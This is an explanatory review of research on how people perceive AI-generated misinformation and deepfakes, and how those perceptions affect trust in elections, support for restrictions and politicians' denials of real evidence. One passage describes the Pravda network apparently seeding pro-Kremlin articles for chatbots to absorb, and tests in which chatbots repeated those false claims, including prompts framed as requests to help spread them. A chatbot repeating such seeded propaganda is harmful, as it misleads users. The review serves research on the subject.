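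### Deepfakes and AI misinformation

In 2023, Saifuddin Ahmed published three studies of public attitudes to deepfakes in the United States and Singapore. Participants thought that deepfakes influenced other people more than themselves, and that they were better than others at recognising them. The third study included a detection test, and the size of the gap participants saw between themselves and others did not predict how well they told real from fake. There was therefore no sign that people who saw a wide gap were right to be more confident. The gap was wider among people with high cognitive ability, who may assume that being clever protects them.

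This differs from Lyons's result for false news, perhaps because people have less skill at detecting deepfakes. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) summarises research in which untrained people often detected deepfakes at close to chance level and tended to be overconfident, although some studies found a modest link between confidence and accuracy. If nearly everyone is guessing, someone who thinks they are much better at it than others is probably wrong about themselves, but may be right that other people can't tell. Ahmed's result is therefore at least as consistent with people underestimating their own vulnerability as with people overestimating everyone else's.

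A detection test also cannot show how much deepfakes influence people. In the experiments with fake videos of Nancy Pelosi and Ursula von der Leyen, viewers doubted the videos but still thought worse of the politician.

People seem willing to admit that AI content could affect them. In *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, Fu and Li (2026) analysed 726 questionnaires and found that respondents recognised that AI-generated misinformation easily influenced them too. *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance*, a study of three countries, found that participants acknowledged their own susceptibility but still saw others as more vulnerable.

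The gap can shrink without people becoming less worried about others. If someone who rates the influence on herself at 2 and on others at 5 later raises her own rating to 5, the gap disappears, but her opinion of other voters is unchanged. The rating of others may matter more than the gap for perception effects. Americans who thought misinformation more persuasive to other people were less satisfied with their democracy, according to Northwestern University's *New research shows perceptions of online misinformation may undermine satisfaction with democracy*.

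People who think others are more easily misled than they are, a belief called third-person perception, also tend to see misinformation as more dangerous. In *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, Altay and Acerbi (2023) surveyed 300 people in the UK and 302 in the United States and tested five possible predictors of how dangerous people think misinformation is, including dislike of new technology and a belief that the world is dangerous. Third-person perception was the strongest predictor in both countries, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.30.

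British respondents rated their own ability to identify false news at 5.1 out of 7, that of their friends and family at 4.2, and that of people in general at 3.5. American ratings were similar. Respondents who gave people in general lower ratings were more worried about misinformation, while their ratings of friends and family made no reliable difference. The fear is mostly about strangers, whose gullibility people are most likely to misjudge, if they misjudge anyone's. Douglas and Sutton's findings are therefore less reassuring, because their participants judged classmates and people in similar circles.

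The "because" in Altay and Acerbi's title implies a cause that the surveys can't establish, since fearing misinformation might itself lead people to think worse of others' judgement. The relationship is also modest, since all five predictors together explained only about 10% of the differences in how worried people were.

Altay and Acerbi warn that their respondents were not necessarily biased, even though 77% thought people in general were more vulnerable than they were. They cite Lyons's finding that some people who think this are right. They still consider the pessimism excessive, because people generally identify false news well in surveys and largely avoid unreliable sources. This argument is reasonable for news stories but applies poorly to deepfakes, which untrained viewers often cannot tell from real videos.

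In a second pair of surveys, Altay and Acerbi showed 599 people alarming headlines about misinformation. Those who were more worried about misinformation were more willing to like and share the headlines. People often don't share what they say they would, but if the pattern holds in practice, people who worry more also do more to spread that worry.

### What people think others believe

Believing that others are easy to persuade is different from believing that they already hold false beliefs. *Misinformation Distorts Perceived Social Consensus, and Interventions Help Correct It* studied the latter in experiments with a total of 6,273 Americans. Participants tended to overestimate how many other people believed false claims, but not how many believed true ones. This is the most direct evidence that people are too pessimistic about how many others believe misinformation.

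This is compatible with Douglas and Sutton's results, because a person can misjudge how many people hold a belief without misjudging how much a message changes it. In the first week, their New Zealand students guessed that classmates were about 1.1 points more pro-gun than they really were, and after the text their guesses were still about 0.7 points too high. Yet they estimated roughly correctly how far the text had moved the class.

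Suppose 10% of voters believe a false claim about a candidate, and a deepfake raises that to 12%. A man who thinks belief rose from 30% to 32% is right about the deepfake's effect but overestimates the share of believers by 20 percentage points. If he then blames the deepfake for all the belief he imagines, he thinks it changed the minds of 32% of voters when it changed the minds of 2%. His mistake about manipulation would come from a mistake about public opinion, and telling him that voters are hard to persuade would not correct it.

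Pessimism may not fully explain these overestimates. People who are unsure of a number tend to guess closer to the middle of the scale. If most false claims have few believers, this tendency alone would make guesses too high for false claims, but not for true claims that most people accept. In all four of Douglas and Sutton's experiments, the average guess about others before any message lay between the true average and the middle of the scale, as this explanation predicts. Comparing false and true claims that equal numbers of people believe would help separate the effect of this tendency from that of a low opinion of others.

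The experiments also found that seeing a false claim made people more likely to believe it, a known effect of repetition, and raised their estimates of how many others believed it just as much. This is a direct effect of misinformation, but it could lead to perception effects later, because someone who has seen the same false claim several times may conclude that much of the country believes it. Media literacy tips and information about social norms each reduced people's own belief in false claims and their estimates of others' belief to a similar extent.

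### What a decisive test would need

To find out whether people overestimate AI's influence on others, researchers would have to compare people's predictions with measured persuasion on the same scale. The chatbot trials have already measured this persuasion. Researchers could describe one of the trials to a representative sample of the public, give the average rating before the conversation, and ask what the average was afterwards. Giving the starting average would keep mistakes about existing opinion from distorting the answers. In the 2025 trials, GPT-4o moved people by about 12 points out of 100, so someone whose answer implied a 25-point shift would be overestimating its influence.

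The people who had the conversations should also estimate how much they were swayed, so that the researcher can separate people's errors about themselves from their errors about others. Paying for accurate predictions would help, since some people may say that AI fools everyone just to express dislike of it. Surveys of this kind are practical, as economists have already asked 6,200 German households to predict the results of an experiment on education policy. The households were far less accurate than professional economists.

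No known study from 2025 or 2026 runs this kind of test on AI persuasion. The closest is *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 278 Americans. Participants imagined buying a product for a friend and rated it after reading its description, again after an AI summary of customer reviews, and again after the reviews themselves. Half saw the reviews before the summary. The summaries shifted opinions, especially when they were negative or came first. Participants consistently ranked the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced their ratings more.

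Wang and colleagues conclude that people often underestimate how much AI summaries affect them. This fits the older finding that people miss changes in their own attitudes. But ranking how helpful something was is different from estimating its influence, because a person can know that something swayed her and still find it unhelpful. Participants also made no predictions about other people, so the experiment cannot show whether they overestimate the effect on others.

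Someone who worries about AI manipulation in an election has to guess how many voters encountered it as well as how it affected them. Douglas and Sutton's participants only had to judge the effect of a message on people who had read it. People who correctly predict the effect of one conversation could still overestimate the effect of everyday AI use if they overestimate how often such conversations happen, so a test of a single conversation could miss this error.

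The field experiment by Velez and colleagues shows how large that error could be. Suppose someone knew the effect of one openly persuasive conversation and assumed that eight weeks with the stealth chatbot must do at least as much. She would overestimate the chatbot's effect at least tenfold. Because her mistake would not come from thinking people more gullible than they are, reassuring her about their good judgement would not correct it.

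## What does believing that others are manipulated do to politics?

A message can change how a person acts without persuading her, because she may act on the belief that it persuaded others. In 2003 the communication researchers Albert Gunther and Douglas Storey described an example from Nepal, where a radio drama was meant to teach health workers to treat patients better. Ordinary listeners who thought the drama had influenced health workers expected better treatment and thought more highly of clinic staff. Gunther and Storey called this "the influence of presumed influence". The effect may also be negative, as when someone who thinks lies have swayed other voters comes to think less of elections.

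Suppose a candidate wins by four percentage points. One voter thinks fakes reached 60% of the electorate and switched one in ten of those people to the winner. Another thinks fakes reached 10% and switched six in ten of them. Both conclude that fakes switched 6% of all votes, enough to have decided the election. Either voter could believe this without having seen a fake.

People who believe that others are manipulated could become less satisfied with democracy, reject the result, or support limits on speech or technology. Researchers have looked for all three responses, but they have studied reactions to misinformation in general much more often than reactions to AI.

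### Satisfaction with democracy

Nisbet, Mortenson and Li (2021) surveyed 2,474 Americans about political misinformation. Those who paid more attention to political news presumed misinformation had more influence on others, especially if they were Democrats or Independents. People who presumed more influence were also less satisfied with American electoral democracy. A single survey cannot show whether the presumption or the dissatisfaction came first, since people already unhappy with democracy may blame misinformation for their dissatisfaction.

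Chloe Mortenson, Erik Nisbet and Kelly Garrett tried to get closer to establishing causation in two studies published in 2026, which Northwestern University summarises. In the first, they surveyed a panel of Americans every three weeks from September 2020 to January 2021, before and after the presidential election. Of the 1,400 people who answered the first survey, 672 completed all eight. In each survey, participants said how widespread they thought misinformation had been, how much they thought it influenced them and other people, and how satisfied they were with American democracy.

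The researchers compared each person's answers with her own answers at other times. When she rated misinformation as one point more widespread, her satisfaction was 0.10 points lower on average. When she rated its influence on others one point higher, her satisfaction was 0.13 points lower. This second link was strongest among liberals (0.25 points) and weaker among moderates (0.09 points), and the researchers found no reliable link among conservatives.

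Comparing people with themselves over time rules out explanations based on stable traits, such as a gloomy temperament, but not events that changed both answers. During those months President Trump refused to concede defeat, and a crowd that believed his false claims of fraud stormed the Capitol. A liberal who watched this could reasonably conclude that lies had persuaded many people and that American democracy was in trouble. Her two answers would then move together even if neither caused the other. Falling satisfaction could also have made people likelier to think that misinformation was fooling others.

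The second study was an experiment with 2,177 American adults shortly before the 2022 midterm elections. Four groups saw an infographic about online election misinformation, and a control group saw nothing. Each infographic described misinformation as common or rare, and as influencing voters or not. The table shows how each group's satisfaction with democracy differed from the control group's.

| What the infographic said about misinformation | Difference in satisfaction (points) |
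|---|---|
| Common and influential | −0.26 |
| Common but not influential | −0.26 |
| Rare but influential | −0.15 (not statistically significant) |
| Rare and not influential | −0.38 |

The last message produced the largest drop in satisfaction, about a fifth of a standard deviation, although Mortenson and colleagues had expected it to raise satisfaction. Its differences from the other three messages were not statistically significant.

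They suggest several explanations. Participants may have been disheartened to learn that misinformation is not to blame for the country's troubles, because the real cause must then be harder to fix. They may have disbelieved the reassuring message and reacted against it, which fits the lower ratings they gave its credibility and accuracy. Or people may have learned from years of alarming news to think badly of democracy whenever anyone mentions misinformation.

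The difference in satisfaction with democracy could also come from how participants were screened. Those who saw an infographic had to pass a comprehension check to stay in the study, and the control group did not. If careful readers tend to be less satisfied with democracy, all four infographic groups would have looked less satisfied than the control group whatever the infographics said.

The experiment is poor evidence that people become less satisfied when they think misinformation influences others. The infographics barely changed what people believed, accounting for 3.9% of the variation in how common they thought misinformation was and 1.2% in how much they thought it influenced others. A message that denied any influence lowered satisfaction at least as much as one that asserted it. The results better support a different claim, that talking about misinformation can do some harm.

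An earlier experiment found that the wording did matter. In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) assigned 1,790 Americans to read an alarmist article about disinformation, a balanced article or nothing. Both articles cited the same studies of the dangers, but the balanced one added research showing that disinformation has limited reach and effects. The table gives each article's effect compared with reading nothing, on seven-point scales.

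| Outcome | Alarmist article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat of disinformation | +0.17 | −0.81 |
| Satisfaction with democracy | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Support for restricting online speech | +0.19 | +0.02 |
| Acceptance of election results | −0.10 (not significant) | +0.08 (not significant) |

The alarmist article had little room to increase fear, because people who read no article already rated the threat at 5.6 out of 7. Its effect on satisfaction barely reached statistical significance, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call for further tests. They expect the effects of repeated warnings to add up over time, which is plausible, but people might also get used to the warnings.

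The balanced article's results make it harder to tell why the alarmist article affected satisfaction. The balanced article reduced the perceived threat almost five times as much as the alarmist article increased it, but it did not measurably change satisfaction. If the perceived threat drove satisfaction, satisfaction should have risen. A weak link is still possible, because the estimate is compatible with a rise of up to 0.19 points. But the alarmist article may have worked in another way, such as by worsening readers' mood.

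In *Too Much Alarmism*, Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues report preliminary results from a similar experiment with about 2,300 people each in Austria and the Czech Republic. Alarmist messages increased polarisation and the perceived threat to democracy. No message, whether alarmist, balanced or reassuring, significantly affected satisfaction with democracy. The American effect may therefore depend on American politics, or it may be too small to appear reliably.

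The evidence on how beliefs about AI relate to satisfaction with democracy comes mainly from surveys. Biddle, Chernykh and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, False Information, and Electoral Integrity Perceptions*, surveyed Australians before and after the federal election of May 2025. Before the vote, 44% said that generative AI would make elections less fair. After it, 68% of that group were satisfied with democracy, compared with 78% of everyone else. The gap shrank when the researchers controlled for personal characteristics and for how much false information people thought had circulated, and the remaining link with views on AI was statistically weak.

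Party loyalty could also explain the link. People who voted for parties other than Labor, which won the election, were more likely to say that false information had spread online. Losing an election gives people a reason both to be dissatisfied and to suspect foul play. Satisfaction across the country rose from 67% to 73% over the election period, despite the widespread worry about AI.

### Accepting election results

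Refusing to accept a result is more serious than being dissatisfied with it, and the experiments give less evidence that belief in manipulation leads people to refuse. As the table above shows, the alarmist article in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment had no clear effect on acceptance. They asked whether people should accept results even when the winning side has repeatedly used arguments based on false information. Someone could endorse that principle in a survey and abandon it when her own candidate loses.

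For *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke divided 1,985 Americans into four groups in June 2024. Three groups read about campaigns using AI for deception, for voter outreach or for internal tasks such as writing, and the fourth read nothing. Reading about deception made people more worried but did not significantly change how fair they thought elections were.

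This result is hard to reconcile with a common view of deepfakes. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how people see a candidate. In the experiments on fake videos of Nancy Pelosi and Ursula von der Leyen, viewers thought worse of the politician afterward. In Jungherr and colleagues' experiment, reading about AI deception did not reduce trust in elections. But their participants learned only that campaigns used AI to deceive, and they might have reacted differently to a report that voters had been deceived.

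The Australian survey suggests that people who worry about manipulation may still accept results because many of them seem to distinguish between a dishonest campaign and a dishonest count. Respondents who thought false information had spread more often were no less likely to say that votes were counted fairly, once the researchers controlled for political views. They were more likely to suspect foreign influence, bribery and the misuse of personal data, though they were also somewhat more likely to report irregularities in the count. Researchers should treat the two kinds of suspicion separately, because claims that the count was fraudulent can reduce faith in elections even without evidence.

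Some survey evidence points the other way. *Effects of AI Disinformation Content Exposure on Political Cynicism* (Bruns, 2026) describes a survey of about 1,200 Americans that Bohan Zhang and colleagues carried out before the 2024 presidential election. People who had seen more AI-generated disinformation thought it was more widespread, those who thought so were more cynical about politics, and more cynical people were more likely to refuse to accept election results. The survey cannot establish that each step caused the next, because cynical people may assume that AI fakes are everywhere and be ready to reject the result for unrelated reasons. Since it preceded the vote, it also could not measure how people reacted to the outcome.

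In the invented town at the start, 2% of the people who heard about the fake clip refused to accept the result. No experiment yet supports a figure like that for AI. *AI-Generated Political Information and Democracy*, the plan for an Australian experiment, describes a more direct test. Participants read about an investigation into AI content in an election campaign. The researchers vary who investigated, how common the false content was and how well voters could identify it. If varying voters' ability to spot fakes changes participants' responses while the amount of false content stays the same, that would be good evidence that beliefs about other voters matter.

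### Support for restricting speech and technology

People who think others are vulnerable may want to protect them. Among those who read no article in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, people who perceived a greater threat tended to be more supportive of restricting online speech (a correlation of 0.37, twice as strong as the link with dissatisfaction). The survey questions included the downside of restrictions. For example, one was whether the government should restrict false information even if this limits what people can publish or read. The alarmist article slightly increased support for restrictions. The balanced article did not reduce it, even though it made people much less worried.

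The largest experimental effect is on attitudes toward AI itself. In Jungherr and colleagues' June 2024 experiment, people who had read about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns were more likely than the control group to agree that the development and use of powerful AI systems should stop immediately and remain forbidden for the time being (38% versus 29%). They also felt less in control of their own lives and were more supportive of regulating AI in elections.

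The increase of nine percentage points is large for a short text, but presumed influence is only one possible cause. Readers may have been angry that campaigns were cheating, whether or not the cheating worked. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to describe the same deception to everyone and vary only how many voters it fooled.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, telling some that one of the two main parties had used AI deceptively and giving a control group no information. Learning of the deception did not lower any of the three groups' ratings of the party responsible, even when it was the party they opposed. Democrats became more supportive of halting AI development, whichever party was responsible. A campaign that deceives voters with AI may therefore lose little public support, while AI developers who had no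 part in the deception face more public hostility.

Whether support for restrictions is a harm is debatable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* warns that exaggerated accounts of AI's effect on elections could lead to poor policy. But in Biddle and colleagues' survey, 55% of Australian respondents said the government should definitely require clear labels on AI content, and they may be responding sensibly to a real problem. Support for a measure counts as a harmful perception effect only if the measure does more harm than good and people would not have wanted it with accurate information. None of these studies establishes both conditions.

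### Operators who profit from seeming powerful

People who run influence operations can benefit if the public overestimates their influence. Convincing a country that manipulation is widespread may be easier than manipulating it. In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, began calling this tactic "perception hacking". It described operators playing on people's fear of interference to create the impression of widespread manipulation, even when the operation is small or does not exist.

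Facebook's main example comes from the US midterms of November 2018. Just before the vote, a website claimed to belong to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had run fake American accounts during the 2016 election. The site boasted of thousands of accounts spreading propaganda and told Americans that their votes had no value because the agency controlled the voting and counting systems. As proof, it listed about a hundred Instagram accounts.

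Facebook had already blocked most of the accounts and soon blocked the rest. It removed 99 Instagram accounts, 36 Facebook accounts and six Facebook pages, far fewer than the thousands the website claimed, and there was no evidence that the agency controlled any vote count. Facebook estimated that about 1.25 million people, just over 600,000 of them in the United States, followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, but that doesn't show that the accounts persuaded them. Eady and colleagues (2023) found that exposure to Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016 was concentrated among strong Republicans, and they found no meaningful evidence that it had changed attitudes or votes.

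Meta has an interest in portraying such operations as failures because they ran on its platforms, and outsiders cannot fully check its figures. There is also little evidence that the 2018 boasts frightened anyone. The term "perception hacking" describes what an operator is trying to do, and the fact that ordinary propaganda often fails is not evidence that perception hacking works.

A more recent dispute concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated in early 2025 that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read them. By one estimate, the main English-language site had about a thousand visitors a month. The Project therefore suggested that the articles might be meant for AI systems, which could absorb them in training or find them through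 web searches. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American who produces pro-Kremlin propaganda in Moscow, told an audience there that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, seemed to confirm the fear in March 2025. It asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, and they repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues published a test of four chatbots in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, in which only 5% of 416 answers repeated disinformation. About 8% mentioned Pravda sites, and most of those included a warning that the source was disputed or unverified.

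Some of this difference comes from the questions. NewsGuard asked about each claim neutrally, then in a way that assumed it was true, and then as someone who wanted help spreading it. The last two kinds help find weaknesses but don't represent ordinary use. The results are also closer than the headline figures suggest. NewsGuard found links to the network's articles in 56 of 450 answers (about 12%), not far from Alyukov and colleagues' 8%. The larger difference is in how often the chatbots endorsed what they found.

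Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite these sites mainly when better sources are missing. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), calls such gaps "data voids" and notes that hostile actors can influence chatbots by targeting them. This explains much of both results, since the network can matter for an obscure rumour but hardly at all for a subject that many reliable outlets cover. It also suggests that publishers can remedy the problem by filling the gaps with accurate information.

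Neither test measured how many people receive a false answer. Suppose one question in a thousand falls into such a gap, and chatbots repeat the network's claim in a third of those cases. Then one answer in 3,000 would repeat the claim. Across hundreds of millions of users, that could still be a large number of answers, but far fewer than a third of everything chatbots write. Someone who remembers only the 33% could conclude that Russia has captured AI, which is roughly what Dougan told his audience Russia could do.

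### Romania's annulled election

The strongest objection to treating such operations as mostly bluff comes from Romania's 2024 presidential election. On 24 November, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put below 10%, won the first round with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election.

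There was good evidence of a real operation. Intelligence documents that the president declassified on 4 December described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, one person's payments of $381,000 to accounts promoting Georgescu, and more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems. The documents compared the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere. The court cited undeclared funding, unequal treatment of candidates and the undisclosed use of digital technology and AI. beSpacific's *A.I. Is Starting to Wear Down Democracy* quotes Madalina Botan, a professor in Bucharest, who says there is "no question" that people already use AI to manipulate voters, and that the operators made content go viral very quickly.

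Going viral shows that many people saw the content, but not how many votes it changed. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the candidate in third place. To put him in the run-off, the operation would have had to win him about one in six of his votes if those voters would otherwise have stayed at home, or half as many if they would otherwise have voted for the third-placed candidate. Either is possible, but nobody has measured the operation's effect on votes. Georgescu also appealed to voters who were angry about prices and distrusted the main parties, and some of them might have found him without help from fake accounts.

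It was less clear who was responsible than it first seemed. In December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced one of the influencer campaigns that helped Georgescu to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. The party said that others had hijacked its campaign. The finding shows why the amount of activity in a candidate's favour is a poor measure of a foreign government's influence, though it does not account for the rest of the operation.

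In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, set out general standards for annulling elections. It said courts should do so only in exceptional circumstances, when violations may have affected the outcome, and should not rely on classified intelligence alone. It also noted that it is hard to prove an online campaign changed the result.

The annulment discarded more than nine million votes. If the operation put Georgescu in the run-off, most of that harm counts as a direct effect of manipulation. If it didn't, officials who overestimated its influence caused much of the harm, as the commanders at Iwo Jima may have done when they withdrew the unit. Even then, belief in the operation's influence would not fully explain the annulment, because breaking campaign finance law is wrong whether or not it wins votes.

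The authorities barred Georgescu from standing in the repeat election in May 2025. George Simion, a nationalist who supported him, won 41% in the first round before losing the run-off to Nicușor Dan. Simion's result suggests that the demand for nationalist politics was real. But some of his voters may have been protesting against the annulment, so his result cannot show how Georgescu would have done in 2024 without the TikTok campaign.

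## Does calling real evidence fake protect politicians?

An exaggerated belief in manipulation could also increase the liar's dividend, because a false claim that evidence is fake sounds more believable to people who think fakes are common. Such claims have helped politicians in experiments, but it is much less clear how much of that help comes from people's fear of fakes.

### How a viewer should weigh a denial

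Suppose a viewer sees a clip of a politician taking a bribe and cannot tell by looking whether it is real. Let *f* be the share of such clips that she believes are fake. Suppose also that innocent politicians always deny a fake clip, and that half of guilty politicians deny a real one. Before the politician responds, the chance that the clip is real is 1 − *f*. After a denial, it is:

0.5(1 − *f*) / (0.5(1 − *f*) + *f*)

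The top of the fraction is the share of clips that are real but denied. The bottom adds the fakes, which politicians always deny. A viewer who thinks 5% of clips are fake would expect 950 of every 1,000 to be real. Guilty politicians would deny half of those, or 475, and innocent politicians would deny the 50 fakes. So 475 of the 525 denied clips, or about 90%, would be real.

| Share of clips the viewer thinks are fake | Chance the clip is real before any response | Chance it is real after a denial |
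|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% |
| 20% | 80% | 67% |
| 40% | 60% | 43% |

A guilty politician does worse by staying silent than by falsely calling the clip fake, because innocent politicians always deny, so silence amounts to a confession. Compared with silence, lying lowers a viewer's confidence in the clip by about 10 percentage points if she thinks 5% of clips are fake, and by 57 points if she thinks 40% are.

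Falsely calling a real clip fake becomes more useful to a politician when viewers overestimate how common fakes are, even if the number of fakes stays the same. Suppose one clip in twenty is fake, but a viewer believes two in five are. After a politician denies a real clip, she thinks there is a 43% chance it is real, while a viewer with accurate beliefs would think there is a 90% chance. The same mistake also helps innocent politicians. When one of them truthfully denies a fake, she thinks there is a 57% chance he is right, compared with 10% for the viewer with accurate beliefs.

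A denial also becomes less informative as more guilty politicians use it, so those who lie benefit when others admit guilt. If every guilty politician denied, a denial would not change the viewer's confidence.

Viewers differ in how common they think fakes are. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes an experiment in which partisans were more likely to dismiss genuine negative news as fake when it concerned leaders of their own party. A politician's supporters may therefore start with more doubt about a damaging clip than his opponents do, which would make them easier to convince that it is fake.

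Whether calling a recording fake protects a politician can also depend on who the politician is. When the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said in 2023 that his opponents had used AI to fake a recording of him, some of the commenters Mohamed studied replied that Ardol was not important enough for anyone to fake his voice.

### Denials of written reports

The calculation covers only whether a viewer believes the clip, but a politician wants support. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured both belief and support in the five experiments mentioned in the first section, which they ran with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician,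 while others read a reply, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation.

The reply either encouraged uncertainty, by saying that nobody can know what is true when there is so much misinformation, or blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then said whether they would support the politician, defend him against critics, vote for him and donate to him. The researchers combined the answers into one score.

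Across the four experiments, Schiff and colleagues found that when participants had read about the scandal, the uncertainty reply raised support by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and the reply that blamed opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of participants said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when the politician falsely claimed misinformation.

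A politician can have fewer opponents without gaining supporters. The study's online supplement, *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”*, shows how people in Study 5, the last experiment, answered the question about support, grouped by whether they belonged to the politician's party.

| Response to "I would support the politician" | No reply | Uncertainty reply | Reply blaming opponents |
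|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's own party: agreed | 31% | 40% | 49% |
| Other party: agreed | 23% | 17% | 23% |
| Other party: strongly disagreed | 42% | 31% | 28% |

Falsely calling the evidence fake won back support among people from the politician's own party. In the other party, it mostly turned strong disapproval into milder disapproval or neutrality, which would rarely change a vote. Schiff and colleagues had expected opponents to resist the claims or even punish the politician for making them, so they describe the benefit as broad. That is true of attitudes, but in an election most of the gain would probably come from supporters and independents who would otherwise have abandoned the politician.

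Whether people believed the lie is less clear. In three of the experiments, the false claims did not measurably reduce belief in the scandal. The researchers suspected that their question was ambiguous, because it asked whether "the story" was true, which could have meant either the scandal or the politician's account of it. In Study 5 they asked whether the politician had said the offensive words. Of the people who saw no reply, 44% believed he had, compared with 36% of those who saw the uncertainty reply and 35% of those who saw the reply that blamed opponents. People who saw a reply were also more likely to say they were unsure.

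Over half of the participants did not clearly accept a true quotation even before anyone denied it, perhaps partly because the researchers had hidden which news organisation reported the story. Outside an experiment, readers often see the report in an outlet they know, so a denial may be less effective.

A fall of eight or nine percentage points in belief could explain part of the gain in support, but lower belief and higher support do not always occur together. In Study 2, people who believed the politician's denial were as likely as others to believe the scandal, which makes little sense if they were weighing evidence. Some may have answered carelessly, since only 39% of participants passed both attention checks. Others may have used their answers to express loyalty. The denial could also have appealed to people who share a politician's dislike of the mainstream media, whatever they thought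 had happened.

PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports that, in the experiment with the fake Pelosi video, Americans who watched it twice thought still worse of Pelosi but did not find the video any more believable.

The false claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with no reply, but only 23% to 33% of the people who saw no reply trusted the media, so trust had limited room to fall. Each participant also read only one or two such claims. Years of hearing politicians call accurate reports fake might have an effect that would not show up in a single session.

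### Denials of video

Participants in Studies 1 and 4 could also see the scandal as a short video. Each study tested two replies, which gave four tests of whether calling a genuine video a deepfake raises support. In Study 4, the reply that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The same reply in Study 1 and the uncertainty reply in both studies made no significant difference.

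Study 4 deserves more weight than Study 1, however. It had 2,146 people in its video groups, compared with 1,254, and 96% of its participants passed both attention checks, compared with 44% in Study 1, according to the *Supporting Material*. When the researchers combined the two strategies in Study 4 and left out the question about donations, which few people answered favourably whatever the politician said, a claim of fakery raised support by 0.11 standard deviations when the evidence was a video and 0.23 when it was text. Calling a video fake may therefore still help a politician, but only about half as much as denying a written report.

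Schiff and colleagues consider several reasons why the results changed between February 2021 and November 2022. The share of people who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. Study 4 also took place just after the midterm elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger, and it used a different survey panel, whose members may have watched the videos more closely. Comparing the two studies does not show how much each of these factors contributed, so the change is weak evidence that growing awareness of deepfakes had already made denials more effective.

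Politicians also replied differently to the two formats, calling a written report false but a video a deepfake. The second is a bolder claim because it implies that somebody deliberately made a fake. Some of the difference between text and video may therefore come from what the politician said rather than from the persuasive power of video.

If denials do fail against video, that also hurts honest politicians. Schiff and colleagues point out that a politician who truthfully denies a convincing deepfake may benefit no more than one who falsely denies a real video.

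Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, reported a much larger effect. Early in 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians, Dade Phelan of Texas or Robin Comey of Connecticut, slurring their words in the legislature. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised, and rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7.

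| Politician | Rating after an apology | Rating after a deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Dade Phelan | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Robin Comey | 3.01 | 4.07 |

On average, the false claim raised the rating by about 1.2 points, or roughly one standard deviation, compared with an apology. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because Schiff and colleagues compared a deepfake claim with silence, which leaves people to make up their own minds about a video. The apology in Grohmann and colleagues' study told people that the video was accurate, which made innocent explanations for slurred speech, such as illness or tiredness, much less plausible. Much of the 1.2-point difference may therefore be what politicians lose by apologising rather than what they gain by blaming AI.

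The experiment gives this reading some support. People who read the deepfake claim rated the video 0.94 points closer to "technically manipulated" on a seven-point scale. Each extra point on that scale went with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher. Multiplying the two gives about 0.2 points, so believing that the video was fake accounts for only about a sixth of the total gain. The other 1.0 point came from something else. For example, a politician who firmly rejects an accusation may seem more decisive than one who apologises, whether or not people believe the rejection.

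Even the sixth is uncertain, because the researchers could randomly assign the statements but not people's beliefs about the video. Someone who liked the politician for another reason may have been readier to call the video fake. If so, the link between the two ratings would partly reflect the effect of liking the politician on belief in the video.

Even people who had read Phelan's apology, which acknowledged the video, were undecided about it on average. They gave it 4.09 on a scale whose midpoint, 4, meant "undecided". Reading a definition of deepfakes immediately before the question may have made them suspicious, or they may have thought that someone had slowed down a real recording. If participants were this doubtful of everything, they would have been unusually ready to believe a deepfake claim.

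Grohmann and colleagues suggest that familiarity explains why their result differs from those of the earlier studies. Half of the videos in those studies were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. Grohmann's German participants were unlikely to have seen a clip from the Texas or Connecticut legislature. That could have made a denial more believable, but it also makes the result less applicable to voters, who usually know something about the politician and have a stake in the outcome. None of the German participants could vote for either politician, and most were students.

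Both sets of data are also older than today's video generators. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) wrote in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, a summary for general readers, that deepfake claims were "currently less believable" than attempts to discredit written reports, but might become more effective as people learned about AI images and video. The experiment in Germany is the only known later test of politicians' own denials. No known study has repeated either design with the public's current knowledge of what AI can produce.

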